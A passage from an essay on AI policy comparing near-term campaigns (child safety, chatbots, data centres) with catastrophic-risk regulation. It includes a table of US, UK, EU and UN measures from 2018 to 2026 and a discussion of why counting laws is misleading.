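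The repeated offers to exempt child-safety laws are a more serious problem for the claim. Both the Blackburn–Cruz compromise and Trump's December order would have exempted some child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz pointed out that the compromise would still have banned "anything that would help where it counts". The compromise failed because Blackburn and her allies did not trust the exemption. Better wording might have satisfied the child-safety groups, and the AI safety community would then have lost its most numerous allies.

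Britain has so far adopted only the narrower rules and has no binding regulation of the most powerful models. Near-term campaigns seem to help with catastrophic risk when they defend a general power to regulate. There is little sign that a law about one harm makes legislators want a law about another.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Leading framing | Legal force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
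| California's Asilomar resolution, 2018 | Neither: safe and beneficial AI | None | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Existential and misuse | None | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2023 | Existential, later security | Public body with no power to delay releases | Companies accept tests voluntarily |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI, 2024 | Both | Binding | Publish information; test and report on the most powerful models |
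| SB 1047, 2024 | Between | Vetoed | Would have required audits and a shutdown capability |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Near-term | Binding | Platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours |
| Defeat of the state-law moratorium, 2025 | Near-term and states' rights | Left state laws in force | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | Between | Binding | Publish safety plans; report incidents |
| SB 243, 2025 | Near-term | Binding; victims can sue | Suicide procedures; protections for children |
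| RAISE Act, 2025 | Between | Binding from 2027 | Publish safety plans; report incidents |
| British rules for all chatbots, 2026 | Near-term | Government promise to extend a binding act | Duties on illegal content |
| GUARD Act, 2026 | Near-term | Approved by committee | Would ban AI companions for minors |
| Data-centre bill, 2026 | Both | Bill | Would halt construction until Congress regulates AI |
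| New York data-centre order, 2026 | Near-term | Binding but temporary | Suspends permits; none on AI |
| SB 315, 2026 | Between | Binding from 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Existential | Bill | Would ban superintelligence |
| White House accord, 2026 | Between | Voluntary | Internal safety teams; outside auditors |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Near-term | Non-binding | Governments continue talks |

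A count of laws would strongly favour near-term campaigns. States had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose, and most of the year's local votes on data centres would add to the campaigns' total. But the count would give a ban in one Ohio town the same weight as a federal law, and it would leave out the defeat of the state-law moratorium because that defeat created no law.

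A count of laws also doesn't show what companies got removed from them before they passed. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that Google was helping to write state chatbot laws in 2026 while seeking loopholes. Two states could therefore both have a chatbot law, but only one law might cover the products that most children use. Congress could also make dozens of state laws unenforceable with a single provision, as the House voted to do in May 2025.
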